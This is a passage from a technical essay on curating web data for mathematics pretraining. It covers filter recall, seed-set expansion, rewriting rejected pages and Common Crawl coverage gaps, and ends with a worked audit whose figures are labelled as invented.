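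A union of filters also keeps the wrong pages that each filter let in. NVIDIA tried to fix this by cleaning every page with Phi-4 and then applying FineMath's classifier, which took far more compute than fastText would have. The researchers found that smaller models could also clean the pages effectively, which would take less compute.

Recovering a missing genre requires new seed documents. DeepSeekMath obtained these by annotating websites by hand. *OProver* (2026), a theorem-proving system for the proof-checking language Lean, automated the process. It trained a fastText classifier on verified proofs, retrieved similar documents, added the highest-scoring ones to the seed set, and repeated the cycle. It then used embeddings to discard any document too far from its nearest seed.

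Without the manual step, such a loop is unlikely to reach a genre that the classifier scores poorly, so someone has to find examples, such as a few thousand worksheets from teachers' websites. Adding them to half a million LaTeX pages would hardly change the classifier, so it is better to train a separate one on the worksheets and keep pages that either classifier accepts. Selecting for diversity, for instance with leverage scores, does not solve this because it only chooses among pages that earlier stages kept.

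Developers can also rewrite pages that filters reject for poor quality. *Recycling the Web* (2025) used a language model to improve low-quality documents, then mixed the results with ordinary web text. It reports that about 82% of the added text came from documents that a filter would otherwise have discarded, and that the mixture worked better than twice as much web data. *RePro* (2025) found that rewritten text worked best when merged with good original text. Both projects dealt with general web pages. Rewriting requires a language model to generate every added token, and it helps only after a developer has identified a page as worth saving.

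### Pages that no filter sees

Each Common Crawl snapshot samples only part of the web, at two to three billion pages. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, estimate coverage from the overlap between successive crawls. A model that treats all sites alike did not fit the data, so they added a permanent core that every crawl fetches and a remainder that changes. The overlap between rounds of DeepSeekMath's data-collection loop is a poor guide to recall for a similar reason, since pages are not all equally likely to be selected.

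Common Crawl decides how much of each website to fetch based largely on the site's position in the network of links. In an October 2026 study, Ostendorff compared the share of each site's known pages that Common Crawl had fetched with the share of those fetched pages that passed a quality filter. Across 5.65 million sites in one 2024 crawl, the correlation was −0.08, so the crawler did not tend to fetch a larger share of pages from sites with higher pass rates.

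The study estimates that this crawl missed 58 million good pages whose addresses were known. It multiplies each site's number of unfetched pages by the share of its fetched pages that were good, assuming the two groups are alike. About 62% of the missing pages were on 369,534 sites, 6.5% of the total. News publishers and scholarly repositories were prominent among the sites with missing pages, which matters for a scientific corpus, but the study did not estimate how many of the pages were mathematical.

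Ostendorff proposes that a crawler first fetch three pages from each site, score them, and then crawl the best-scoring sites in full. In simulations on pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, this collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as crawling every site to the same shallow depth. Nobody has trained a model on the result.

This policy would also carry a filter's bias into the crawl. If a classifier scores worksheets poorly, the crawler will stop after three pages on a worksheet site, and nobody can audit the pages it did not fetch. Ostendorff suggests reserving part of the crawl for wider exploration. A small, well-defined gap may be simpler to fill by collecting the sources directly, as Yandex did when it followed links to gather Russian legal codes.

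### A worked audit

Suppose a developer wants a corpus of school mathematics and filters 100 million raw pages for LaTeX and other formula markup, keeping 1.2 million. The figures in this example are invented.

1. **Define the subject and fix the filter.** The developer lists the genres that should be present, such as lessons, forum answers, worked exams and worksheets, and makes no changes to the filter until the labelling is finished.
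2. **Label 500 kept pages.** Of these, 400 are mathematical, so precision is 80% and the corpus holds about 960,000 mathematical pages.
3. **Label 6,000 random rejects.** Twelve are mathematical, or 0.2%, which implies about 198,000 missed pages. Recall is about 83%, but with only twelve finds it could be anywhere from roughly 73% to 90%.
4. **Split the results by genre.** Nine of the twelve missed pages are worksheets, compared with eight of the 400 mathematical pages in the kept sample. That implies about 148,000 missed worksheets and 19,000 kept ones, a recall of 11%. Recall for everything else is about 95%.
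5. **Search for useful pages.** The developer writes questions that pupils might ask, finds 300 useful worksheets with a search engine, and looks up their addresses. The corpus has 30, the filter rejected 150, and the raw collection never had the other 120. Even a perfect filter would find only 60% of them.
6. **Repair the filter and the collection.** The developer gathers 2,000 worksheets from teachers' websites, sets 500 aside, and trains a second classifier on the rest. It scans the rejects with a low threshold, and a larger model checks what it finds. The developer also fetches more pages from the sites that had the 120 missing worksheets.
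7. **Measure again with fresh labels.** The twelve missed pages guided the repair, so they cannot test it. The 500 reserved worksheets give a quick check of the new classifier, and a new sample of rejects gives the new overall recall.
8. **Test the result by training.** The developer continues the pretraining of two copies of the same general model for the same number of tokens. One trains on the original corpus, and the other on a version in which recovered worksheets replace a tenth of the text. Both corpora exclude copies of the test questions, and the developer repeats each run to see how much scores vary by chance.

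The tests should include word problems without notation, problems with formulas, and general text. If the second model solves more word problems and does no worse on the other tests, the worksheets are worth adding, though a longer run should confirm the gain. If the scores are the same, the general model may already have learned the worksheets' content in earlier training. A model trained from scratch on the same corpus could still need them.
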